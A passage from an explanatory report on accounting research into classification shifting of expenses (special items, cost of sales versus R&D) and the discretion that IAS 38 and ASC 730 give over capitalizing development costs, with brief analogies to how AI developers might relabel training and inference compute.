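Both signs reverse in every alternative version. Taken at face value, these versions show that companies with large special items had unexpectedly low core earnings and then recovered, as troubled companies ordinarily do. McVay argues that without accruals the predictions are far too high for struggling companies, and that this error hides any sign of shifting.

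That explanation has some support. Among companies with core earnings of zero or higher, the version without accruals gives a positive coefficient of 0.041. However, shifting can turn a small core loss into a core profit, so this comparison partly selects companies by the outcome it is meant to explain.

The results for the hand-sorted charges are more robust. Without accruals in the prediction, the coefficient for charges where companies could hide ordinary expenses is only weakly significant at 0.092 (t = 1.44), but the reversal is strong at −0.263 (t = −3.51). The accruals problem also seems unlikely to explain why these charges differ from write-offs, because write-offs involve no cash and should be affected most. Still, McVay's main estimate for the full sample depends on a disputed predictor, and she calls her reliance on an imperfect model a limitation.

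### Attempts to repair the model

Barua and Cready took the doubt seriously enough to ask, in the subtitle of *Classification Shifting and Special Items*, whether the pattern was earnings management or "a research design consequence". They were also two of the four researchers who published the best-known reply.

Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010) gave that reply in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting*. They predicted core earnings with a model that doesn't depend on accruals from special items, which removes the mechanical link described above. They also used quarterly instead of annual accounts, so they could test both whether and when shifting happened.

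Fan and colleagues found that shifting was more likely in the fourth quarter than in the first three. This would be expected if managers shift expenses to reach an annual target, since by then they know how far short they are. It isn't obvious why a fault in the arithmetic of the prediction would produce the same quarterly pattern.

Fan and colleagues also found more evidence of shifting when managers seemed to have little room left to manipulate accruals, and when companies met various earnings benchmarks. The first result suggests that managers use shifting as a substitute for other kinds of earnings management. Fan and colleagues concluded that their evidence broadly supported McVay. It supports the existence of shifting but doesn't restore the 2.2% figure as a measure of its size.

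Researchers have applied a similar method to other lines of the income statement. Barua, Lin and Sbaraglia (2010), in *Earnings management using discontinued operations*, found signs that companies moved operating expenses into discontinued operations, the results of businesses they had sold or were closing. Here too, companies appeared to do it to meet or beat analysts' forecasts.

Abdalla and Clubb (2024) tested the accruals objection in the most recent re-examination, *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*. Their model checks whether including accruals causes bias and controls for other errors in measuring shifting. They found strong evidence of shifting and rejected the hypothesis that accruals bias the result. The amounts they identified as shifted also helped forecast later earnings in the way hidden ordinary expenses should.

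One group of researchers removed the suspect accruals and still found shifting, and another tested the accruals and found no bias. Together, these results make it unlikely that the whole pattern comes from one badly chosen predictor, though neither explains the sign changes in McVay's table.

### Spending cuts and distressed companies

Another objection is that core earnings can be unexpectedly high for an innocent reason. A company having a terrible year may take a restructuring charge and also cancel its advertising and staff training. Its core earnings improve because it has spent less, then fall the next year when it starts spending again. The accounts show unexpectedly high core earnings followed by a reversal, even though every expense is on the correct line.

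McVay tried to rule this out in two ways. She divided the companies into five groups by performance and found signs of shifting in all five, whereas emergency spending cuts should be concentrated in the weakest. She also controlled for changes in research and development spending, and her results barely changed. But companies can cut other spending too, and many do hardly any research.

In *Classification Shifting*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Ahmedabad, Nagar and Sen (2016) added controls to the original model for management decisions that affect discretionary spending in general, and for those that affect inventory, such as overproduction. Their model predicted core earnings better than the original, and they still found shifting in accounts from 1990 to 2010.

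They concluded that the original model seems to overstate the amount of shifting, because it doesn't control well enough for the performance of struggling companies. Their own model also detected shifting that the original missed, through the types of special item that offer the most room for it. For the period from 2001 to 2010, when more detailed data on special items were available, Nagar and Sen found that shifting had continued and grown.

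Companies in financial distress probably have the strongest motive to shift expenses, but the predictions are weakest for them. In US data from 1989 to 2010, distressed companies appear more likely than healthy ones to inflate core earnings by shifting, apparently to meet or beat earnings benchmarks. The special items involved include restructuring and settlement costs, as well as write-downs and impairments of goodwill (the premium a company paid when it bought another business). The goodwill result is hard to reconcile with McVay's hand-sorted test, which treated goodwill write-offs as items where a company could not hide expenses. Either distressed companies have found a way to hide expenses there, or the estimates for them still contain some of the effects of distress itself.

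### Could the labels be honest?

Stecher and Penno (2019) argue in *A Theory of Classification* that the reporting patterns usually attributed to manipulation would arise even if no company misreported anything.

Their argument uses a mathematical game between a company and an investor. The company has gains and losses and knows how long each is likely to last. It can divide them into core earnings and special items however it likes, as long as everything it calls core is likely to last longer than everything it calls special. The investor sees the labels and decides what the company is worth.

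In the simplest case, a company has one gain and one loss of equal size. If the gain is more lasting, the company can put it in core earnings and call the loss special, and investors will value the company more highly. A company whose loss is more lasting can't do the same without breaking the rule. Honest labeling therefore puts losses among special items and gains in core earnings, so we can learn little about a company's honesty from finding many losses among its special items. *A Theory of Principles-Based Classification* (Konvalinka, Penno and Stecher, 2020), a later version of the argument, adds that this flexible rule would make share prices more informative than even the best fixed rule about which transactions count as recurring.

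The argument is a good reason not to treat every convenient label as a deception, but it doesn't refute the evidence for shifting. *A Theory of Classification* assumes that an auditor, court or other authority can make companies respect the ranking, so its model excludes the conduct in dispute. Borden's classification of its marketing expenses broke that ranking, and the SEC had to intervene afterward. The reversal is also hard to explain as an honest signal. If an expense labeled temporary appears among a company's ordinary costs a year later, the signal was wrong, although an optimistic manager may have believed it.

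### Predicting the special items

Another approach is to predict special items instead of core earnings. Cain, Kolev and McVay (2018), in *Detecting Opportunistic Special Items*, predicted the size of a company's special items from what had happened to the company, including mergers, a shrinking workforce, operating losses, falling sales and poor share returns. They treated anything above the predicted amount as "opportunistic".

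The sample had 104,495 company-years between 1989 and 2016. When special items exceeded the predicted amount, each dollar of excess was associated with 36 cents less in combined earnings over the second and third years afterward. The predicted part of special items was associated with higher later earnings. These results are consistent with the idea that the excess contained recurring expenses, while the rest reflected real reorganizations.

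Cain and colleagues also looked for outside confirmation, which is rare in this research. When a company restates, or corrects, its earlier accounts, the correction can show that an item was misclassified. The researchers searched descriptions of restatements for words such as "severance" and "nonrecurring". The typical chance of a restatement linked to special items was 2.65%. That chance rose to about 3.0% with an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in the opportunistic part.

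The effect is modest, and the evidence for it is rough. Cain and colleagues acknowledge that their word search picked up many irrelevant restatements. The effect of the opportunistic part differed significantly from zero, but not from the effect of the predicted part.

Estimates of scale vary even more. This method classifies about 60% of special items as opportunistic. Cain and colleagues consider that too high, because it also includes genuine special items that the equation failed to predict. A stricter version, which uses data from later years, puts the share at 31%.

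Neither figure is directly comparable with McVay's 2.2%, which covers only ordinary expenses from the same year. The newer estimates also include expenses that belong to other years. For example, a company might depreciate a machine too slowly, which overstates its earnings for several years, and then write off the machine's remaining book value as a special item. This changes when profit is reported as well as how the expense is classified. Even allowing for the difference in scope, estimates of how much of the average special item is mislabeled vary greatly.

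### Effects on share prices and investment

Shifting would do less harm if investors recognized it. They may well notice that core earnings are higher than expected, but a manager can attribute this to the restructuring, and investors may not learn the real cause until the expenses return.

McVay tested for this disappointment by measuring share returns over the year beginning four months after the accounts closed. Companies that combined high unexpected core earnings with large special items did worse by an estimated 9.6%, after she adjusted for several known influences on returns. The result was only weakly significant (t = 1.80), and it lost significance when she included companies that analysts didn't follow. For 1996 to 2002, when investors were paying more attention to adjusted earnings, the estimate was 19.1% (t = 2.01).

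*Income classification shifting and mispricing of core earnings* (2015) found that the market overestimated how long core earnings would last at companies that had shifted expenses. High core earnings were also followed by worse returns at these companies than at others. This suggests that investors paid too much for earnings that shifting had inflated.

Abdalla and Clubb disagree. Using their improved measure, they found that share prices were broadly consistent with investors understanding the shifted expenses. They also found signs that investors might misjudge the rest of the special items, but further analysis suggested that compensation for risk was a likelier explanation. Since these studies measure shifting differently, they may not cover quite the same companies, and whether investors are fooled remains an open question.

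Classification shifting may also harm a company's own investment decisions. *The real consequences of classification shifting* (2023), from the European Accounting Association (EAA), describes Anagnostopoulou and Malikov's study of North American non-financial companies from 1990 to 2019. They measured how strongly each company's investment responded to its growth opportunities, assuming that an efficient company invests more when its prospects are better. Investment responded much less in companies that appeared to shift expenses.

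Researchers suggest two explanations for the link between shifting and bad investment. Lenders and shareholders may have a poorer idea of how much of the company's profit will last, and managers may come to believe their own flattering figures. The link was stronger where managers had fewer chances to learn from similar companies, which fits the second explanation. However, the measure of shifting builds on McVay's method, so it may pick up some troubled companies, which have other reasons to invest badly.

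### Why the test cannot identify one company

Even if the method is sound, it is little help in showing that a particular company shifted expenses. In the company-years with large special items, those items averaged 22.2% of sales. If 2.2% of that amount was shifted ordinary expenses, core earnings were overstated by about 0.5% of sales. The standard deviation of unexpected core earnings across the sample is 14.8% of sales, about thirty times as much. In any one company, a new competitor or a lost customer could easily outweigh the effect of shifting.

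Special items explain only 0.03% of the variation in unexpected core earnings, but researchers can detect the effect because they average over many companies. If the prediction errors are independent, averaging over 8,043 company-years makes the typical error about ninety times smaller. A similar model for AI developers' inference compute would have far fewer companies to average over.

The dispute over accruals has mattered so much because averaging does not remove errors that all the predictions share. A larger sample would only have made a biased estimate look more certain.

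The reversal test also comes late, because it needs the following year's accounts. By then the manager may have met the forecast and collected the bonus. Cain and colleagues designed their simpler method for use in real time, but it labels 60% of special items opportunistic. Among companies with special items, its results correlate at only 0.36 with those of the more demanding version, so the two will often flag different companies.

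An auditor or regulator could still use these models to decide which accounts to examine first. To show that a particular charge contains ordinary expenses, they would then have to look at the invoices, contracts and payroll records behind it.

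## Do firms also move costs between cost of sales and research?

The companies McVay studied appeared to move expenses out of core earnings. A company can also move an expense between two lines within core earnings, such as from cost of sales to research and development (R&D). An AI developer's cost of sales is mainly the cost of running models for customers, and its research costs include training. The division between cost of sales and R&D is therefore the closest equivalent in company accounts to the division between inference and training in a compute ledger.

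### Two gains from one entry

Suppose 10 of the simple company's 25 in administrative expenses is research. Its gross margin (gross profit as a share of sales) was 42% last year and is on track to be 40% this year. Before the accounts are published, a manager records 3 of production costs as research.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of goods sold | 60 | 57 |
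| **Gross profit** | **40** | **43** |
| Research | 10 | 13 |
| Other administrative expenses | 15 | 15 |
| **Core earnings** | **15** | **15** |

The company now beats last year's margin, although its core earnings are the same. *Do Firms Specifically Manage Gross Margin Ratio* argues that gross margin matters more to a company's valuation than other parts of earnings, especially when the company has missed its earnings forecast. Such a company may find it easier to improve its margin than to beat the forecast.

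The entry also makes the company look more innovative, because its research spending appears to be 13 instead of 10. According to Mohanram, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *Does Financial Information Presentation Format Matter*, investors tend to regard research as an asset that will bring in future profits. They tend to regard most other administrative expenses as costs of the current year. A manager who only wants the company to look more innovative can take the 3 from other administrative expenses and leave the gross margin unchanged. Stock exchanges can add to the temptation. China's STAR Market emphasizes research so heavily that some companies may exaggerate theirs before listing, according to Zuo and Shen in *The Impact of R&D Information "Window Dressing" on the Long-term Value*. Tax credits for research are another possible motive.

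Managers have room to do this because production and research often share people and buildings. If engineers develop a new process on the factory floor, someone has to decide how much of their pay and the factory's overheads counts as research.

The SEC found in 2003 that MaxWorldwide had recorded $26 million of regular operating expenses, about a fifth of its total, as research for 2001 and 2002. The SEC concluded that the company had done no real research in either year (Shen, 2013, *Over-Reporting of R&D by Classification Shifting within Core Earnings*).

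### When gross profit is higher than predicted

In *Gross profit manipulation through classification shifting*, Poonawala and Nagar (2019) found that managers move cost of goods sold into operating expenses so that gross margin just meets the previous period's. They move these costs into both administrative and research expenses, but are more likely to use research.

Their method resembles McVay's, with gross profit in place of core earnings. Ezat, in *Gross Profit Manipulation through Classification Shifting*, a later study of Egyptian companies, follows their approach and predicts gross profit (GP) with this equation:

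GP(t) = b0 + b1 × 1/TA(t−1) + b2 × GP(t−1) + b3 × ACC(t−1) + b4 × ACC(t) + b5 × SALES(t) + b6 × GROWTH(t) + b7 × DECLINE(t) + error

TA is total assets, and the other quantities are divided by last year's total assets so that large and small companies are comparable. ACC, GROWTH and DECLINE have the same roles as in McVay's equation.

Ezat uses a second equation to predict administrative expenses from last year's expenses, accruals, sales and share returns. An alternative version from Poonawala and Nagar uses the company's market value, its value relative to its assets, its internal funds and its change in sales. The test then compares the two prediction errors. If the equations predict gross profit of 40 and administrative expenses of 25, and the company reports 43 and 28, both are 3 higher than predicted. If the two errors tend to rise together across many companies, some of them may be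 moving production costs from cost of sales to administrative expenses.

An honest change of business can produce the same pattern. A company that replaces a cheap product with a premium brand will probably earn more on each sale and spend more on marketing. The link with margin targets matters because a new brand might raise the margin by any amount, and there is no obvious reason for the new margin to be just above last year's.

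Other studies have had mixed results. *Do managers manipulate gross profits* (Nagar, 2016) found in US data that companies misclassified cost of goods sold as other operating expenses, and that companies in more competitive industries were more likely to do so. *Gross profit manipulation in emerging economies* (Bansal, Kumar and Kumar, 2021) applied Poonawala and Nagar's model to Indian companies and found misclassification aimed at reaching the industry's average margin.

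Ezat's main test found no significant expense shifting in 494 company-years from 2016 to 2018 (coefficient 0.014, t = 0.32). Egyptian companies seemed instead to inflate gross profit by recording other income as operating revenue. However, when Ezat let the result vary with institutional ownership, the coefficient rose to 0.286 (t = 2.65) for companies without institutional shareholders, such as pension funds and banks, and was much lower where institutions owned more of the shares. Some Egyptian companies may therefore shift expenses too, but the sample is small and the result depends on which version of the test is used.

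### When research is higher than predicted

Shen also studied shifting between cost of sales and research, but from the research side, using 14,722 company-years of US data from 1975 to 2011. The sample covers ten industries, of which software and pharmaceuticals are the largest, and excludes companies that spent 0.5% of sales or less on research.

Shen first predicted how much each company's research spending should have changed during the year. The predictors included its previous research spending, sales, profit before research costs, cash flow, investment in equipment, debt and share returns. Like McVay, Shen ran a separate regression for each industry and year.

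The second step was to compare the unexpected change in research expense with the change in all other operating expenses. If companies relabel ordinary costs as research, research expense should be unexpectedly high when other expenses fall. The coefficient was −0.011 (t = −7.12) for the full sample and −0.064 (t = −17.1) for the larger companies, about half of the sample.

The full-sample effect is highly statistically significant but small. When the change in other operating expenses is one standard deviation lower (28.7% of assets), research spending exceeds its prediction by an extra 0.3% of assets, compared with average research spending of 13.2% of assets. The coefficient is also hard to convert into an amount shifted, because the regression holds profit before research costs constant, and most operating expenses directly affect that profit.

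A fixed budget for all operating costs could produce the same pattern, because companies that spent more on research would have to spend less on everything else. Shen reasoned that such a budget should produce a negative link between any one type of cost and the rest, so Shen repeated the test for two other types.

| Cost with an unexpected change | Link with the change in all other operating expenses |
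| --- | --- |
| Research | −0.011 |
| Administrative expenses, excluding research | 0.078 |
| Cost of goods sold | 0.123 |

Only research moves in the opposite direction from other costs. This is good evidence against a general budget limit, although a company could still keep its total spending within a limit by cutting research when other costs rise.

Shen also found a partial reversal. A rise in other operating expenses went with unexpectedly *high* research expenses the following year, but the coefficient was only 0.004 (t = 1.98).

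The pattern was stronger when managers had more reason to shift expenses or fewer alternatives. In quarterly accounts, the coefficient was −0.006 in the first three quarters and −0.028 in the fourth. It was also more negative in companies that had missed their earnings forecast and in those whose chief executive was retiring at 63 or older. In the retirement test, companies whose chief executives were staying showed no significant sign of shifting, so the average may include many companies that did not shift expenses.

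Shen found a clear negative link between research and other administrative expenses (−0.014, t = −3.25), but only a marginal one between research and cost of goods sold (−0.005, t = −1.68). The link with cost of goods sold is Shen's most relevant result for the comparison with inference and training, but also one of the weakest. Shen had expected it to be weaker, because it is easier to persuade an auditor that an office cost is research than that a production cost is.

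Poonawala and Nagar found that companies that misclassify production costs prefer to move them to research, which seems to conflict with this. The two findings may be compatible, since Shen's test averages over all companies with research spending, and most of them have no reason to move production costs in a given year. Poonawala and Nagar looked for shifting by companies that just meet a margin target. If only a few companies shift production costs, a broad average could easily miss them.

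### Did companies change the label or the work?

A company close to missing its margin target can also change its operations, for instance by overproducing. Ezat, Fan and Liu found in 2017 that managers used real earnings management of cost of goods sold to reach gross margin targets. An unusually high gross margin near a target is therefore weak evidence of relabeling unless another line is also unusually high.

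Real changes in spending can affect the research line too. *R&D Expense Management During Initial Public Offerings* reports that some companies underspend on research around the time they first sell shares to the public, and others overspend. A company might also assign idle production engineers to development work during a slow year and bring them back when orders recover. Its production costs would fall and its research costs would rise, then both changes would reverse, even though the company labeled every cost correctly.

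Qiao (2024), in *The impact of R&D classification shifting in high-technology industries*, directly addressed the possibility of overinvestment. Using data on high-technology companies from 1988 to 2012, Qiao found that shifting cost of sales into research made companies more likely to meet or beat gross margin benchmarks. These companies later had less productive research, lower share returns and worse operating performance. Qiao used five methods to check that the measure captured shifting.

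A doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, with the same title as Qiao's article, *The Impact of R&D Classification Shifting in High-Technology Industries*, adds case studies and attributes the lower productivity to the shifted costs, which produced no innovations. Its findings are also nearly the same as the article's, so the two should not count as independent confirmations.

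Relabeling would explain low research productivity, since a factory's electricity bill won't lead to a patent even if the company reports it as research. But wasteful research also produces few patents, so low productivity can show only that some of the reported research was worth little. It takes other evidence to tell whether the company did poor research or relabeled other costs.

Shen's evidence on later performance has a similar weakness. Shen flagged companies whose research spending rose unexpectedly while other costs fell, and which had raised too little cash to pay for a real expansion. Over the next five years, their monthly share returns were about 0.6 percentage points lower than those of matched companies. The matched companies had also raised little cash but had not cut other costs in the same way, so the flagged group may include more companies that were shrinking.

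Mohanram and colleagues compared two figures that Chinese companies gave for their research costs in the same year. Companies disclosed their 2017 research costs in the notes to that year's accounts. From 2018, they had to show research on its own line of the income statement, and their 2018 accounts also gave a 2017 figure for comparison. Companies under more pressure from their peers revised the 2017 figure upward by more. The research done in 2017 could no longer change, so these companies must have changed what they counted as research.

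This is the clearest evidence that companies relabel ordinary costs as research, though some of the revisions may have been honest corrections prompted by the new format. The relabeled costs also came from general and administrative expenses. Researchers still have to infer the shifting of production costs from regressions.

### A thinner body of evidence

The evidence for shifting into research is much weaker than the evidence for shifting into special items. McVay's sample was about five times the size of Shen's, and other researchers have retested her result with models designed to remove its main flaw. Much of the work on gross margins depends on one model and its variants, so an error in that model could affect several results. Nagar wrote one of the US studies and co-wrote the paper that supplied the model for the Indian and Egyptian studies.

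Current accruals, the disputed predictor in McVay's test, are also used to predict gross profit. If a company's administrative expenses are high because it has made a large allowance for customers who will not pay, its accruals fall and so does its predicted gross profit. Its actual gross profit may then look too high even if the company has shifted no costs. Ezat's main version reduces this problem by also using accruals to predict administrative expenses, but the alternative version does not.

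Research on companies preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time gives a reason not to rely on such models alone. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings* (2025) describes a study of later corrections to these companies' accounts, which contradicted some researchers' earlier claim that misreporting was pervasive among them. Corrections miss any errors that nobody discovers, but they don't depend on a model of what a normal company looks like. A similar study of costs wrongly recorded as research would be valuable.

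The MaxWorldwide case and the revised Chinese figures support the conclusion that some companies move ordinary costs into research. It is much less certain how often they move production costs in particular, or how much they move.

### Why a developer would move compute the other way

These companies overstate research. The equivalent for compute would be to record inference as training, which would bring a developer closer to a legal threshold. A developer trying to stay below the threshold would instead record training as inference.

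Shen found only weak evidence that companies record research as other costs. Even when research was not unexpectedly high, it had a small negative link with other operating expenses (−0.004, t = −2.41). Shen suggests that some companies may be hiding research, perhaps to keep competitors from learning about it, but that something other than shifting could also explain the result.

The accounting studies also provide little evidence about recording training as research experiments, because a company's accounts would normally treat both as R&D. The relabeling would change the compute ledger without moving any cost to a different line of the income statement.

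In company accounts and AI compute alike, people can move costs between research and sales when the work on both sides uses the same resources. The size of the line that receives the costs probably matters whichever way they move. Shen found somewhat stronger signs of shifting in companies that already spent more than their industry's median on research, where extra costs would be less conspicuous. The relabeled synthetic data was similarly inconspicuous in the developer's large inference line.

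A developer would also face conflicting incentives. Recording training costs as inference would lower its gross margin, while recording inference as research would raise the margin but could inflate its reported training compute. It could report both a high margin and low training compute only by labeling the same work differently in its accounts and its compute ledger. Someone with access to both records could look for discrepancies, but would first have to match the company's spending on chips to the operations behind a particular model.

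## How much choice do IAS 38 and ASC 730 leave over research and development costs?

Moving a cost from production to research doesn't change the year's profit. A company that develops new products may also be able to capitalize part of the cost, which means recording it as an asset, such as a nearly finished program, and deducting it from profit over later years. If the company expenses the cost instead, it deducts the full amount at once.

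International Accounting Standard 38 (IAS 38) requires companies that use international standards to capitalize some development costs. US companies mainly follow Topic 730 of the US Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 730), which generally requires them to expense both research and development costs.

### The six criteria in IAS 38

The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004) divides a project into a research phase and a development phase. Research is planned investigation that seeks new scientific or technical knowledge. Companies must expense research costs because they cannot yet show that they have an asset that will probably bring in money. Development applies knowledge to a plan or design for something new or much improved, before commercial production or use begins. A company must capitalize development costs once it can demonstrate six things.

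| What the company must demonstrate | What this mainly rests on |
| --- | --- |
| Completing the asset is technically feasible | A forecast, supported by test results |
| It intends to complete the asset and use or sell it | Management's own plans |
| It is able to use or sell the asset | Partly facts, such as legal rights, and partly a forecast |
| The asset will probably bring future economic benefits | A forecast of demand or usefulness |
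| It has the technical, financial and other resources to finish | A business plan, perhaps with a lender's support |
| It can reliably measure what it spends on the asset | Timesheets and cost records |

Only the last criterion is mainly about record-keeping. Intention is the hardest for outsiders to check, because only the managers who report it know it directly.

Under IAS 38, a company has to capitalize development costs that meet all six criteria, so it has no formal choice. In practice, managers can delay concluding that a project is feasible if they prefer to expense the costs, or conclude it sooner if they want a higher profit.

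The line between research and development also depends on managers' decisions. Designing and evaluating possible alternatives for a new product is research, while designing and testing the chosen alternative is development. If engineers ran the same test on a prototype before and after management chose it, the first test would count as research and the second as development.

IAS 38 limits the freedom to capitalize. A company that cannot separate a project's research phase from its development phase must treat all of the spending as research, and it cannot later capitalize a cost it has already expensed. In one of the standard's examples, a company spends 1,000 on a new production process during a year and meets the criteria for capitalizing costs on December 1. It expenses the 900 spent before then and capitalizes the 100 spent in December. If it had met the criteria a month earlier, it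 would also have capitalized November's spending.

The following year the company spends another 2,000, which brings the asset to 2,100. It estimates that it can recover only 1,900, so it must write off 200. This check makes it harder to keep a failed project on the books, but it depends on another estimate by management.

### The US rule and its software exceptions

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, generally requires companies to expense research and development costs but makes exceptions for software. Under ASC 985-20, a company that develops software to sell or license capitalizes the costs it incurs between establishing technological feasibility and releasing the product.

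ASC 350-40 covers software for a company's own use, including software that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. The existing rules divide such a project into stages. Companies expense the costs of the preliminary stage, when they compare options, and capitalize eligible costs of the next stage, such as coding and testing. They also expense staff training and maintenance. A company that sells access to a program could therefore capitalize a different amount from one that sells copies of a similar program.

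The FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (2025), formally ASU 2025-06, removes these stages. Companies had trouble telling one stage from the next because programmers now tend to work in short, repeated cycles. Under the new rule, a company starts capitalizing costs once management has authorized the project and committed funding, and once it is probable that the company will complete the software and use it as intended.

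Completion doesn't count as probable while the software has novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not yet shown to work, or while the company is still substantially revising what the software must do.

In one of the FASB's examples, a company approves a budget for novel software on February 1 of the first year. It resolves the uncertainty about the software's development on March 1 of the third year and finishes testing on April 1, so it capitalizes one month of costs out of 26. If management had judged the uncertainty resolved six months earlier, the company would have capitalized seven months.

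The new rule applies to financial years beginning after December 15, 2027 (KPMG, *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting*, 2026), though companies may adopt it earlier. The FASB expects little change for most types of software and possibly less capitalization of software provided over the internet. It accepts that companies in similar circumstances may still report different results, and argues that management is best placed to judge the facts. Crowe's *ASU 2025-06* predicts that auditors will spend less time matching activities to stages and more time on the evidence for management's judgments.

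Even before this change, US companies capitalized more research and development (R&D) spending than one might expect from the general rule. Canace, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for R&D*, surveyed 184 experienced financial officers. Over 90% said their companies capitalized at least some R&D spending, and the capitalized amount was about 22% of annual R&D spending. Archival data also showed widespread capitalization. Software explains only part of this, since US companies also capitalize research equipment that they can later use for something else.

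### A project costing 100 over two years

A hypothetical company earns 80 a year before the cost of a project. It spends 50 on the project in each of the first two years, and the resulting product is in use for the next two. If the company capitalizes the cost, it deducts half of the total in each year of use, which accountants call amortization. The table ignores tax.

| | Expense everything | Capitalize from the start of year 2 | Capitalize everything |
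| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit, year 1 | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| Profit, year 2 | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Profit, year 3 | 80 | 55 | 30 |
| Profit, year 4 | 80 | 55 | 30 |
| **Total** | **220** | **220** | **220** |

The company spends the same cash in every column and earns the same total profit over the four years, but its profit in any one year can differ by 50. In this respect, capitalizing is closer to accrual manipulation than to classification shifting, which leaves each year's profit unchanged. WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, fraudulently changed the timing of its profit by recording ordinary network costs as assets.

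The date the company meets the criteria can matter as much as the choice of method. If it meets them halfway through year 2 instead of at the start, it must expense 25 of that year's spending, which lowers the year's profit from 80 to 55.

Some subtotals never include a capitalized cost, even as it is amortized. EBITDA, which loan contracts often use, is one of them because it leaves out amortization. The company's EBITDA over the four years is 220 if it expenses the whole project and 320 if it capitalizes everything. A borrower close to breaking a loan condition could therefore gain from capitalizing, much as it could from relabeling an expense as a special item.

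Capitalizing also weakens the incentive to cut research. Canceling 10 of research spending raises this year's profit by 10 if the company would have expensed all of it, but by only 5 if it would have capitalized half.

### British companies that had to switch

Before the UK adopted international standards in 2005, British companies could choose whether to capitalize development costs that met criteria much like those in IAS 38. Afterward, listed companies had to capitalize them. *R&D Accounting, Earnings Management, and Investment Efficiency* (Oswald, Ryu and Zarowin, 2023) compared 134 companies that switched from expensing to capitalizing with 141 that expensed under both sets of rules. The second group did only research or had development costs that never met the criteria.

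Oswald and colleagues measured how often companies cut their R&D spending when matching the previous year's amount would cause a loss but spending less could allow a profit.

| Companies that could avoid a loss by cutting | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to capitalizing: cut spending | 61.0% | 32.7% |
| Switched to capitalizing: cut reported expense | 61.0% | 55.8% |
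| Continued to expense: cut spending | 53.3% | 45.9% |

Only the first change is statistically significant. After switching, companies cut their real spending about half as often as before, but reduced the expense in their accounts almost as often. The pattern was similar when the target was the analysts' forecast. The share of switching companies that cut spending fell from 62.8% to 39.7%, while the share of other companies that did so rose from 50.0% to 62.0%.

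The companies did this by capitalizing more of their R&D. The capitalized share of a switching company's R&D rose by an average of 11.2 percentage points when the company entered the position in which a cut could save it from a loss, compared with 1.2 points when it left that position.

This is good evidence that companies used capitalization to reach earnings targets, but it doesn't show how. Oswald and colleagues could not separate research from development in the accounts, so they could not tell whether companies moved money to later-stage projects or only changed the labels. They argue that it doesn't matter which happened, because the company avoids a damaging cut either way, but the difference is important for judging whether the labels were accurate.

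Canace and colleagues' survey suggests that at least some of the shift from expensed to capitalized research costs reflects real changes in spending. Financial officers said that companies facing an earnings shortfall were often willing to cut research expenses, but not in ways that would cause lasting harm, such as dismissing scientists or delaying trials. They said companies often redirected the money to research spending that could be capitalized. The survey can't show how many companies also relabeled work, because respondents would have had good reason not to mention it.

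Oswald and colleagues also tested whether the companies invested better after the switch. They measured how closely R&D spending followed a company's opportunities, as estimated by Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the accounting value of its assets. The switching companies as a whole did not improve (t = −0.11). Those that could avoid a loss by cutting R&D improved compared with similar companies that continued to expense it, but the result was only weakly significant (t = 1.92).

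Two further checks support the link with accounting. The switching companies did not become less likely to cut administrative spending, which they still had to expense. The effects also did not appear when Oswald and colleagues reran the analysis as if the rules had changed two years earlier or later. However, 43% of the switching companies were in computer-related industries, while 30% of the others were in medicine, so the two groups may have faced different conditions despite the statistical controls.

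The sample also leaves out 96 companies that capitalized in some years and expensed in others under the same rules. Some may have had projects that met the criteria only in certain years. Others may have been using their discretion most actively, so leaving them out could hide part of that behavior.

Oswald and colleagues describe two other studies. Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) found that companies reporting R&D became more efficient after Germany required them to switch from expensing to capitalizing. Dinh, Sidhu and Yu (2019) compared US software companies, which can capitalize some development, with other technology companies, which generally can't. The software companies were less likely to underinvest when they had short-term reasons to do so. Increases in their capitalized costs were associated with fewer research cuts, mainly when earnings were falling. The two groups differ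 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the British one.

### Does the discretion inform or distort?

Managers usually know more than investors about whether a project will succeed. If managers capitalize only the promising projects, investors can learn some of what managers know from the accounts. If companies had to expense all research and development costs, one with a nearly finished product would look the same as one that had spent the same amount on a dead end. A few investors told IASB staff that they still find the distinction between research and development useful.

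In the UK before 2005, mostly weaker companies capitalized development costs, because they needed the higher reported profit, according to a 2022 study by Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin. Stronger companies avoided capitalizing because investors might take it as a sign of financial weakness. The choice was therefore better evidence of a company's need for profit than of the quality of its projects. Once capitalization became mandatory, investors could no longer use it to identify companies that needed the profit.

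The jump in the capitalized share near earnings targets also suggests distortion, since there is no obvious reason for projects to become feasible just when a company needs more profit. Investors told the FASB that different levels of capitalization made companies' earnings hard to compare, and some worried about how much the decision depended on management's judgment.

But the same discretion seems to have protected real research. In the North American study of classification shifting, companies that appeared to shift expenses invested less efficiently, while some of the British companies invested more efficiently once they could adjust their accounts instead of their spending. Requiring all companies to expense all research and development costs would make profits easier to compare, but might lead some to cut research again. Tracking which projects later earned money and which ones companies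 wrote off would give a better idea of how honestly companies labeled their costs.

### Both boards reconsider the border

IASB staff asked companies and accountancy firms about modern software development for *Potential changes to some aspects of the definition and recognition requirements* (2026). Many said the line between research and development was blurring. A few accountancy firms said larger companies tended to expense everything, while smaller ones were more likely to capitalize as much as possible. Some companies lacked the detailed timesheets needed to separate the costs, so even the easiest of the six criteria to check can be difficult to meet.

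Research and development are even harder to tell apart in AI projects. In the IASB's *Other potential test cases* (2026), staff report that companies struggle to separate research, development, enhancement and maintenance when they continually update an AI application. Companies typically expense the costs because they can't demonstrate feasibility and future benefits until late in the project.

A few people also asked whether the ban on capitalizing "training" applies to training an AI application. The ban was meant for staff training. A company usually cannot capitalize that because it doesn't control the benefits, since a trained employee can leave.

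On November 19, 2026, 12 of the IASB's 13 members voted to begin a targeted review of when companies should record intangible assets and to improve what companies disclose about them (IASB, *Intangible Assets*, 2026). In May, the IFRS Foundation (2026), which oversees the IASB, had listed a consultation document on intangible assets for 2028. The six criteria will therefore probably remain in force for some years.

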